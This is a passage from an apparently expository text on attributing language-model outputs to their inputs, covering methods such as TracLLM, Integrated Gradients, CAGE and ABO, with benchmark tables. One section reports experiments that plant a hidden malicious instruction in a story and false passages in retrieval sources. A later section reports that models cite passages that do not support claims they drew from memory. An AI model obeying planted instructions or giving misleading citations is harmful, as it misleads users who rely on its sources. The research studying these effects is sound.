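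Suppose a user wants the five most influential of 200 passages. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25, scores each group and keeps the five highest-scoring ones. It splits each of those in half, scores the ten new groups, keeps the top five again, and repeats this until each group contains one passage. This takes about six rounds. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, although the early runs use long texts.

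To score a group, TracLLM estimates its Shapley value by adding the groups in random orders, but it averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%, instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues explain this with the passages "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". The second passage contributes much to the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" only if the first has already been added, so averaging over both orders would hide its importance. The full system also combines several scoring methods by taking each passage's highest score.

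Wang and colleagues tested the search by planting false information. In one experiment, they hid the same malicious instruction in five places in a long story. In another, they added five false passages to the source material for a question-answering system, each written to produce the wrong answer. The table shows the share of affected passages that each method recovered with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues gave ContextCite 500 ablations so that it took about as long as TracLLM.

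| Method | Hidden instructions found | Time per answer | False passages found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 18% | 464 s | 24% | 33 s |
| ContextCite | 69% | 648 s | 83% | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 84% | 645 s | 89% | 144 s |
| Each passage on its own | 83% | 5 s | 87% | 2 s |

Leave-one-out scores fail here because the planted passages are redundant. The last row shows a much simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the answer. It came within two percentage points of TracLLM in about one-hundredth of the time. It works when each passage is enough by itself, as most of the planted ones were. It would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, which needs both passages. An investigator could sensibly try the faster method first and use TracLLM when no single passage explains the answer.

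### A limit on the number of runs

The methods above save time on typical documents, but they don't guarantee scores close to the exact ones. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for leave-one-out scores under an assumption about the model.

Their algorithm gives each token a dial w between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the token alone and 1 removes it from the model's attention. The dial scales the final attention weight, so turning it up always reduces the token's share, which AtMan's suppression does not guarantee. The log-probability of the answer becomes a smooth function of all the dials, and a Taylor series can describe it:

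φ(w) = φ(0) + first-degree terms + second-degree terms + …

One backward pass gives the first-degree terms for every token. Gradient methods usually use only these terms, and they can be inaccurate because fully deleting a token is a large change. Liaw and colleagues estimate the higher-degree terms by moving all the dials together in random directions and measuring how the gradient changes. These measurements are the sketches in the paper's title. The algorithm then runs exact deletions for the few tokens whose estimates look least certain.

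The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-degree terms shrink quickly. The overall size of the terms at degree r must be at most C / 4ʳ, where C is a constant. The method then achieves an error of at most ε × C with high probability, using a number of model calls proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, regardless of the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

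The constant factors are large, however. With ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the values used in the proof require more than 110,000 calls, so the proof guarantees fewer calls than one per token only for prompts with more tokens than that. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives. Algorithms often need less work in practice than their proofs suggest, but the paper's experiment is too small to show how much less. It used one prompt with 12 passages and a one-billion-parameter model, and Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn might have been faster. The estimated higher-degree terms shrank over the first four degrees, which is consistent with stability.

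Even an exact result would still be a set of leave-one-out scores, with zeros for redundant sentences.

### Models that return only text

Many commercial services return text without the probabilities that most of these methods need. Probabilities for newly generated text would not be enough, because attribution requires the probability of the original answer after the prompt is changed.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Can an outsider use it with text alone? |
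|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | Not in its standard form |
| AttriBoT | Probability of a fixed answer | Only by scoring the answer with a smaller open model |
| MExGen | Probabilities or text | Yes |
| TracLLM | Probabilities or text | Yes, in a modified version |
| Sketching | Gradients and control of attention | No |

TracLLM's text-only version compares the wording of the new and original answers, while MExGen offers several measures of similarity, including BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meanings. The results only roughly match those based on probabilities. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked parts of a text both ways on two small models, the average rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.58. A deletion can make an answer much less likely without changing the generated text, and text-only methods miss this. This matters most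 for close decisions, where a reader would want to know that a deletion had nearly changed the answer.

An outsider could also ask the model which parts of the input it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had the large open model DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its summaries, and compared these rankings with MExGen's text-only scores. MExGen had a higher area under the curve on two collections of articles, with 12.7 against 10.5 on one and 14.1 against 13.5 on the other. With a smaller model whose probabilities were available, MExGen led by much more, with 18.9 against 9.5.

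### Which scores people preferred

None of these results involved human readers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did show MExGen's scores to people, in an online survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants saw news articles with coloured highlights, together with summaries written by a small model. They compared pairs of highlighted versions, choosing which seemed to better explain how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

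Comparing scores based on BERTScore with scores based on the model's probabilities, 57% of participants thought the BERTScore version was more faithful and 35% chose the other. They preferred the BERTScore version by a wider margin, 64% to 31%. Yet in the automated tests, the probability-based scores had performed well most consistently across different ways of measuring the effect of a deletion. Participants also rated C-LIME as more faithful than a SHAP-based version of MExGen, although the two had performed almost identically in those tests.

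The survey measured plausibility and preference, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge. It didn't test whether the highlights helped anyone correct the model, and could hardly have, because the researchers chose examples without obvious errors.

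## Integrated Gradients and a translated sentence

Integrated Gradients gradually changes the whole input from a blank to its actual value and adds up how sensitive the output is to each part along the way. It needs access to the model's internals, but, unlike the simplest ablation methods, it doesn't need a separate run for every word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for models that make one prediction per input. With a language model, the result depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. In the earlier translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", it can trace "noir" to "Le chien est" or to "black".

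### Adding up gradients along a line

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the input caused the output to rise. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

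Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is how far input i moved from its baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2. Since x moved by 2, its score is 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

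The scores always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (2, 3).

1. The line passes through the points (2α, 3α).
2. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the line and averages 3/2. Since x₁ moved by 2, its score is 3.
3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α on the line and averages 1. Since x₂ moved by 3, its score is also 3.
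4. The scores add up to 6, which is f(2, 3) − f(0, 0).

Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point alone would have given 6 and 6, which add up to twice the actual change. Leave-one-out scores would also have been 6 and 6, because setting either input to zero makes the product zero.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, each input in this example scores 3.15, and the total of 6.3 is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%. They advise developers to check the total and add more points if it is off.

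For text, the calculation moves every token's embedding from zero to its actual values, then adds up the scores of the numbers in each embedding to get that token's score. An embedding halfway along the line usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero embedding isn't a valid input either, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs therefore also applies to Integrated Gradients.

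Their main argument for the method is mathematical. They could not find an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they listed properties a good method should have. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. Later proofs reach the same method from other properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

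Other reasonable methods can give different scores from Integrated Gradients. If f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

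Completeness also doesn't show how the inputs worked together. In the earlier example of two sentences, the log-odds rise from −4 to +4. Suppose the log-odds are −4 + 8(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) when either sentence is enough, and −4 + 8x₁x₂ when the answer needs both. Integrated Gradients, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives each sentence a score of 4 in both cases. Like Shapley values, these scores can't show whether the answer would stay the same if one sentence were removed.

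### Three maps for "noir"

Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. Most of the score for "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning". The researchers scored only the English words, but in a chat model, the translated words already written could receive scores too.

Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst makes five choices, which he calls an attribution contract. The table applies these choices to "noir".

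| Choice | Next word | Next word, prompt only | Whole sentence, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of all four French words |
| What is held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | All four French words |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | One token at a time | One token at a time | One token at a time |
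| Eligible features | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

The first map gives more weight to "Le chien est" and the second to "black". The third covers the whole sentence, so it should also give weight to "dog", which accounts for "chien".

Holding a word fixed means leaving it in the text and not changing it during the calculation. In the product example, if x₂ stays at 3 throughout, the line runs from (0, 3) to (2, 3), and the gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 at every point. The score of x₁ is now 6 instead of 3, although neither the function nor the final input has changed. The score of x₂ is 0 because x₂ didn't change, which doesn't mean it was unimportant.

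The process is the same in all three columns because most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with masked text and fill it in over several rounds, in no fixed order. An analyst can then ask in which round the model produced its final choice of "Paris", a question that doesn't apply to a left-to-right model.

### How much the choices change the scores

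Nguyen measured the effect of these choices in the experiment mentioned earlier, which put 120 factual questions to OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model. He applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each answer token, which is the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. With all earlier tokens eligible, the attribution divided as follows, ignoring plus and minus signs:

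| Part of the text | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens from the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt, with the developer's general instructions | 10% |

Much of the attribution to formatting went to a marker at the start of the text, which has no content but receives a lot of the model's attention. A saliency map that hid the formatting would leave out more than a third of the total attribution.

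Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model's earlier words fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Log-probability instead of logit | 0.57 | 60% |
| Probability instead of logit | 0.62 | 54% |
| Probability instead of log-probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a token's log-probability always rises and falls with its probability. At any single point, their gradients rank the inputs identically, since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points. Near the baseline, the text is almost blank and the right answer is usually very unlikely, so dividing by p makes these points count for much more in the log-probability version. A user who sees only a coloured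 map can't tell which version produced it, and about half of the most brightly coloured words could depend on that choice.

Some methods deliberately vary the score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate gradient scores for one candidate token, the whole next-token distribution, and the model's uncertainty. In a close decision, a reviewer might well want to know what made the model uncertain as well as what favoured the winning answer.

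The completeness rule also fails for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the input moves along the line, the router can suddenly switch experts and make the output jump. Suppose the output stays at 0, jumps to 1 halfway along and stays there. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the scores add up to 0 although the output changed by 1.

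On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the total score and the actual change was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Using more points, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, did not reliably shrink the gap. When Nguyen made the router keep its original choices all along the line, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

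The rankings were still informative. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first damaged the prediction more than removing tokens in random order for 91% of the answer tokens tested. Restoring the highest-scoring tokens first worked better than restoring them in random order for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to these results, so a large gap is a poor reason to reject a ranking. But random order is a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that a ranking is good enough to find the cause of a particular mistake.

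### A false figure in a summary

Suppose a company's annual report says that revenue rose by 4% in 2025 after falling by 14% in 2024, and a model's summary says "Revenue rose by 14%". An editor wants to know where the 14 came from and uses Integrated Gradients to score every earlier token, including those in the summary. "Revenue rose by" gets most of the score because those words make a number likely, and the annual report gets very little. The editor may conclude that the model invented the figure and tell it to stick more closely to the source.

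This is the self-attribution fallacy described earlier. If the editor holds the summary's words fixed and scores only the report, the map may point to the 14% fall in 2024. The model would then have used the source but confused two years, so telling it to use the source would not help. Nguyen describes a similar hypothetical case. His experiment used answers of at most 16 tokens and didn't test how people read the maps.

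### Why this word and not that one

Even if the editor's map scores only the right parts of the text, words that explain why the summary contains a percentage at all could dominate it. The editor wants to know why the model wrote "14" instead of "4". In 2022, when GPT-2 was still a common test model, Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods to answer this kind of question in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*.

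Yin and Neubig's example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". An ordinary gradient map gives the highest score to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" makes "crying" and "walking" likely too. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when they compared "barking" with "walking", the word "stop" stood out.

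The deletion version of their method subtracts one leave-one-out score from another:

contrastive score of i = [log p(a | x) − log p(a | x without i)] − [log p(b | x) − log p(b | x without i)]

where a is the word the model chose and b is the alternative. Suppose deleting "from" lowers the log-probability of both "barking" and "walking" by 3. The two effects cancel and "from" scores 0. If deleting "stop" lowers "barking" by 1.5 and raises "walking" by 0.5, "stop" scores 2.

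A contrastive score can also show whether one word decided the outcome. If "barking" was ahead of "walking" by 1.2 in log-probability and "stop" scores 2, the model would have preferred "walking" by 0.8 without "stop". The AtMan score of 1.214 for "French" could not show this because it covered only the winning word. The contrast also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, which Nguyen found to matter, because the difference between two words is the same in both. However, somebody has to name the alternative. This is easy for a yes-or-no decision, but an editor who can suggest "4" has probably already found the mistake.

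Yin and Neubig tested whether the explanations helped people predict GPT-2's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words the model had favoured. Yin and Neubig selected the cases so that GPT-2 was right in half of them.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
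| Gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Deletion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive deletion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations helped a little, but when GPT-2 was wrong, the students still did hardly better than a coin toss. For the deletion method, adding the contrast raised the accuracy of the students' predictions by only 1.5 percentage points, but it raised the share of explanations they rated useful by 18 points.

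Contrastive maps also show that a model's own earlier words sometimes explain its choice of the next one. When a translation model rendered "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" in French, it had to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it". The contrastive map highlighted "nouveau vase" in the French text the model had already produced, because the choice depends on the gender of the French noun. Similarly, a good map for "noir" should highlight "black" when the alternative is "blanc" (white), and "chien" when the alternative is the feminine "noire".

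### Tracing influence back through the reasoning

Holding the model's previous words fixed can also hide the cause of a mistake. In the earlier example, a man's age follows from his year of birth. If the model gets the year wrong, explaining the wrong age means tracing it to the year, and the year to the source document.

This problem grows when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, gave an eight-billion-parameter model questions that required several facts from a long text. As the reasoning became longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of input tokens included 26% of the input tokens that mattered when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first, although its answers were correct both times.

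CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, passes the influence of intermediate sentences back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build it on top of an existing attribution method. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier sentence, including the generated ones.
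2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
4. For each route from a prompt sentence to the answer, multiply the shares along the route, and add up the results for all routes.

Suppose a prompt says that Tom has three boxes of four pencils (sentence A) and gives away five pencils (sentence B). The model first writes that Tom starts with 12 pencils, then that he has 7 left. With invented shares, the calculation looks like this:

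| | Sentence A | Sentence B | "12 pencils" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct share in "12 pencils" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Direct share in "7 left" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share in "7 left" after tracing back | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 | – |

If the analyst simply ignores the intermediate sentence, B looks three times as important as A. After the tracing, A has the larger share because the model used it to calculate the 12. For longer reasoning, a matrix A of all the direct shares gives every route at once:

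A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term contains the direct links, the second contains the routes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum has a finite number of terms because influence only runs forward through the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added to the prompt. They counted a necessary sentence as covered if it got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by an average of 40%. With leave-one-out scores and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, coverage rose from 23% to 42.5%. Even the best combination reached only 64%, so many necessary sentences still got too little or too much weight. Walker and Ewetz also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, and CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, usually by a modest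 amount.

CAGE makes its shares add up to 1, which removes useful information. In the earlier example, deleting a document lowered the log-probability of "Berlin" by only 0.02, because the model already knew the answer. CAGE would scale up this small effect, so the answer would seem to come entirely from the text. Someone looking for statements the source doesn't support should look at the original scores as well. CAGE also replaces negative scores with zero, which hides sentences that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores and not dividing the scores into shares, but the totals became unstable and the results were worse.

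The calculation also treats each sentence as a single unit. If an intermediate sentence contains two facts and the answer uses only one, CAGE passes influence back to the sources of both. Working with single tokens would be more precise, but the computing time rises quickly. Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output, because it explains each token separately. Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole stretch of text in one pass and then repeats this for the reasoning behind it. It was more than 130 times faster than existing methods, and even one step back through the reasoning improved the results.

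Following only the strongest route can miss important evidence. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reasoned about a photograph of an officer. The part of the image showing the officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct influence on the answer alone, and 51st when they followed the single strongest route. It ranked second when they summed all the routes, much as CAGE does, because its influence had passed through many words in the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge".

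AI agents make the chains even longer because they look things up and act over many steps. In an airline conversation from *Tokengeist*, an agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Direct attribution gave its highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Tracing the claim back step by step led to the customer's statement about a health problem and to the booking record. Such tracing also helped locate where wrong values had entered a conversation. A supervisor can use the trace to see which messages to check, but still has to find out whether the policy covers that health problem.

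## Tests in which the true source of an answer is known

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from deletion tests, which favour methods that calculate their scores by deleting text. A more independent test uses an answer whose source the researchers already know, usually because they planted it. Attribution methods do less well on these tests, partly because people mean different things by the source of an answer.

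### How a test can favour a method

The linear datamodeling score suits ContextCite because ContextCite learns its weights from the same kind of random deletions that the score uses. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller compared four methods on three models and three collections of text. ContextCite had the best linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations, from 0.77 to 0.97. TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal states instead of deleting text, scored between 0.11 and 0.56. This test can't show whether TokenShapley is a worse method or measures something else.

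*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a simpler bias in a faithfulness measure called Soft-NS. Soft-NS treats each word's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. It blanks out the other words and measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to the original ones. The measure is meant to favor methods that give high scores to the words that matter, but it also favors methods that give high scores to every word, because they keep more of the text.

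Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words identically. The test keeps 1.8 words on average for one method and 1.26 for the other, so the method with the higher scores will usually look more faithful. Huang and Chan's results for film reviews show how large this effect can be:

| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
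|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing, an ablation method | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat all six established methods in this comparison. Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words. In the example, α = 2 turns the higher set of scores into the lower one, so the two methods tie. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

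With this correction, random numbers came last on average on both models tested. A companion measure tests whether removing the high-scoring words causes a large change. On that measure, random numbers still beat three of seven established methods on a Llama model. Most methods beat random numbers only when at least half of the words remained. This may be because the methods misrank the most important words, or because the model needs much of the surrounding text to do the task at all.

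### A password hidden in an essay

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested seven existing methods on answers with a planted source. They hid a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin" in a long, unrelated text, part of which was about taking earplugs to an island off Maine. Then they asked the model for the password. It could not have learned the answer in training, because the place is invented. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every token of the prompt and calculated

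hit ratio = (scores of the instructions, the password sentence and the question) / (scores of the whole prompt)

The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. AT2 is a 2025 method from developers of ContextCite, and ABO is the fix Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
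| Gradient multiplied by input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The existing methods gave irrelevant text about 80% or more of the total score even at 1,000 tokens, and more than 94% at 10,000 tokens. In an example scored with AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

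The falling percentages partly reflect dilution, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as a collapse in long prompts. The relevant text stayed at about 72 tokens while the irrelevant text grew tenfold. AT2 gave the relevant tokens 2.8 times an equal share of the total score at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. They stood out more in the longer prompt, but thousands of small scores elsewhere added up to a larger total. A reader who looks only at the few highest-scoring words may do better than the hit ratio suggests, but one who reads the scores as shares of responsibility would be badly misled.

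Another of their experiments supports this. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on what remained. With 90% of the tokens left, the model answered about 82% of the questions correctly using either AT2's or ABO's scores. With only 5% left, it answered 36% correctly using AT2's scores, 51% using ABO's, and none using a baseline that treats all tokens alike.

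The password test counts the instructions and the question as hits, so a method can score well without pointing to the password. It also assumes that the irrelevant text had no influence. Deleting an irrelevant paragraph could slightly change the probability of "Yin", and a faithful method should then give that paragraph a small score.

ABO, short for attention bias optimization, gives each token an adjustable number α and adds it to the token's attention scores throughout the model. A program then searches for the numbers that minimise

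−log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ × [σ(α₁) + σ(α₂) + … + σ(αₙ)]

Here σ converts each α to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers these values, so a token ends up with a high value only if extra attention to it makes the answer more likely. The search has to run again for every answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its results vary between runs. The search also measures how much extra attention would help, which can differ from how much the model relied on the text. A passage that supports the answer might get a high score even if the model hardly used it.

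Zhang and colleagues also corrected mistakes by raising a model's attention to words it had overlooked. The model had answered 50 arithmetic problems wrongly because it overlooked a word, such as "remaining" in a problem about a quarter of the remaining students. With its attention to those words raised, it solved 45 of the 50. However, the researchers had picked the words by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a saliency map would have found them. A map of what the model relied on might well highlight an overlooked word only faintly, and the reader would have to notice that the model should have relied on it more.

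### When the model already knows the fact

A model can't already know an invented password, but real documents contain many facts that the model also learned in training. Trinh and colleagues created this overlap deliberately by fine-tuning (further training) three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any documents to consult, the training raised accuracy from 42% to 77% for Llama 3 and from 54% to 97% for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

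For each of 1,987 questions, they then assembled a context from six passages, three from the documents used in fine-tuning and three from documents the models had not seen. They scored the passages before and after fine-tuning. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly.

The earlier example, in which sentences A and B each suffice for the answer, explains the shift. Suppose B is missing from the document but the model learned the same fact in training. Deleting A doesn't change the answer, because the model can still use the fact it learned.

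| Score of sentence A | Only A supplies the fact | A and B both supply it | A supplies it and the model knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| ContextCite, before shrinkage | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Shapley values and ContextCite can detect A and B because some of their runs leave out both sentences. Removing more sentences at once doesn't help detect the stored fact, since deleting text doesn't delete what the model has learned.

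Fine-tuning also changed how the methods ranked the passages. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that weights the top places most and equals 1 for identical rankings. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, while two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3. Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so only a comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text could show how much of the reordering came from the new knowledge.

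They then adapted the four methods to label each passage as already known or new to the model. The labels were right about half the time, with a best result of 52%. Guessing would give 50%, because the two kinds of passage were equally common. Part of the failure probably comes from the labelling rules, which generally treat a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. A passage can also score low because it is irrelevant or another passage repeats it.

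### Deleting a fact or changing it

Trinh and colleagues regard the low scores as a failure because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the content. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains. But zero is the correct leave-one-out score here, since the answer didn't depend on the passage being there.

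The zero doesn't show whether the model took the answer from the passage this time. Changing a fact can reveal more about that than deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had followed the passages, and if it gave the original value, it had relied on memory.

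A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could supply the original value without any passages for 220 of the tested claims. It still followed the altered passages in 191 of these cases (87%). Deleting the original passages would often have changed its answers little, since it could have answered from memory. A passage can therefore have a deletion score near zero even though the model would have copied whatever value it contained.

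Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, reached a similar figure using the model's internal states. They removed the answer from the passage when the model could supply it from memory and left it in when the model could not, so that each answer had only one available source. A simple classifier trained to tell the two cases apart from the internal states reached an accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1. When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage.

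These two results agree, which is encouraging, but Brink and colleagues had no independent way to check the cases with two sources. The classifier also became less reliable when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage. Each model needs its own classifier, which can show only that an answer came from the context, not which passage it came from.

For someone correcting mistakes, the overlap matters most when the passage and the model's memory contain the same error. If an outdated figure appears in both, for example, the passage would score near zero even though it contains the mistake. Deletion works much better when the passage is wrong but the model had learned the right answer, because removing the passage removes the reason for the wrong answer.

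### Citations that point to the wrong source

The same question applies to a model's own citations. Wallat and colleagues, whose estimate of up to 57% was given earlier, tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the model the original question again.

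| Document to which they added the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the model repeated the original statement. The 57% figure is the rate at which the model accepted one kind of planted document, so it doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are false. Wallat and colleagues also assumed that the added words didn't change how the model found the answer, and they acknowledge that testing this would require examining the model's internal states.

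Abbas and colleagues measured reliance on memory more directly, by changing facts in the passages so that none contained the original value. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory cited a passage, even though the passages could not support those claims. Claims taken from the passages had citations at about the same rate.

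The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the researchers moved dates in the passages by two to five years, and for 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the experiment left the original date in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. All the figures come from cases where the passages contradict the model's memory. In ordinary use the two usually agree, so the answer alone doesn't show which one it came from.

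Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the claims from memory without asking the question again. They rated each method by how often it would rank a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated check that a passage supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite, tested on one model | 0.51 |
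| Change in the model's uncertainty about the disputed value when the passages are added | 0.70–0.88 |

They argue that the support check failed because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, where even a perfect check would find the claim well supported. But it can't explain their result, because the cited passages in the experiment did not contain the claimed value, and the checker missed the wrong number.

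The best method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. It mainly detects whether the fact was already in the model's memory, but even when it was, the model often follows the passage. At best, 45% of the claims the method flagged as coming from memory actually did, so a reader who acted on the warnings would be wrong more often than right.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

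Experiments can test only particular models and questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit that applies to a whole class of methods. Their theorem concerns attempts to use attribution scores to infer how a model would respond if its input changed slightly. Under three conditions, those inferences can be no better than random guesses:

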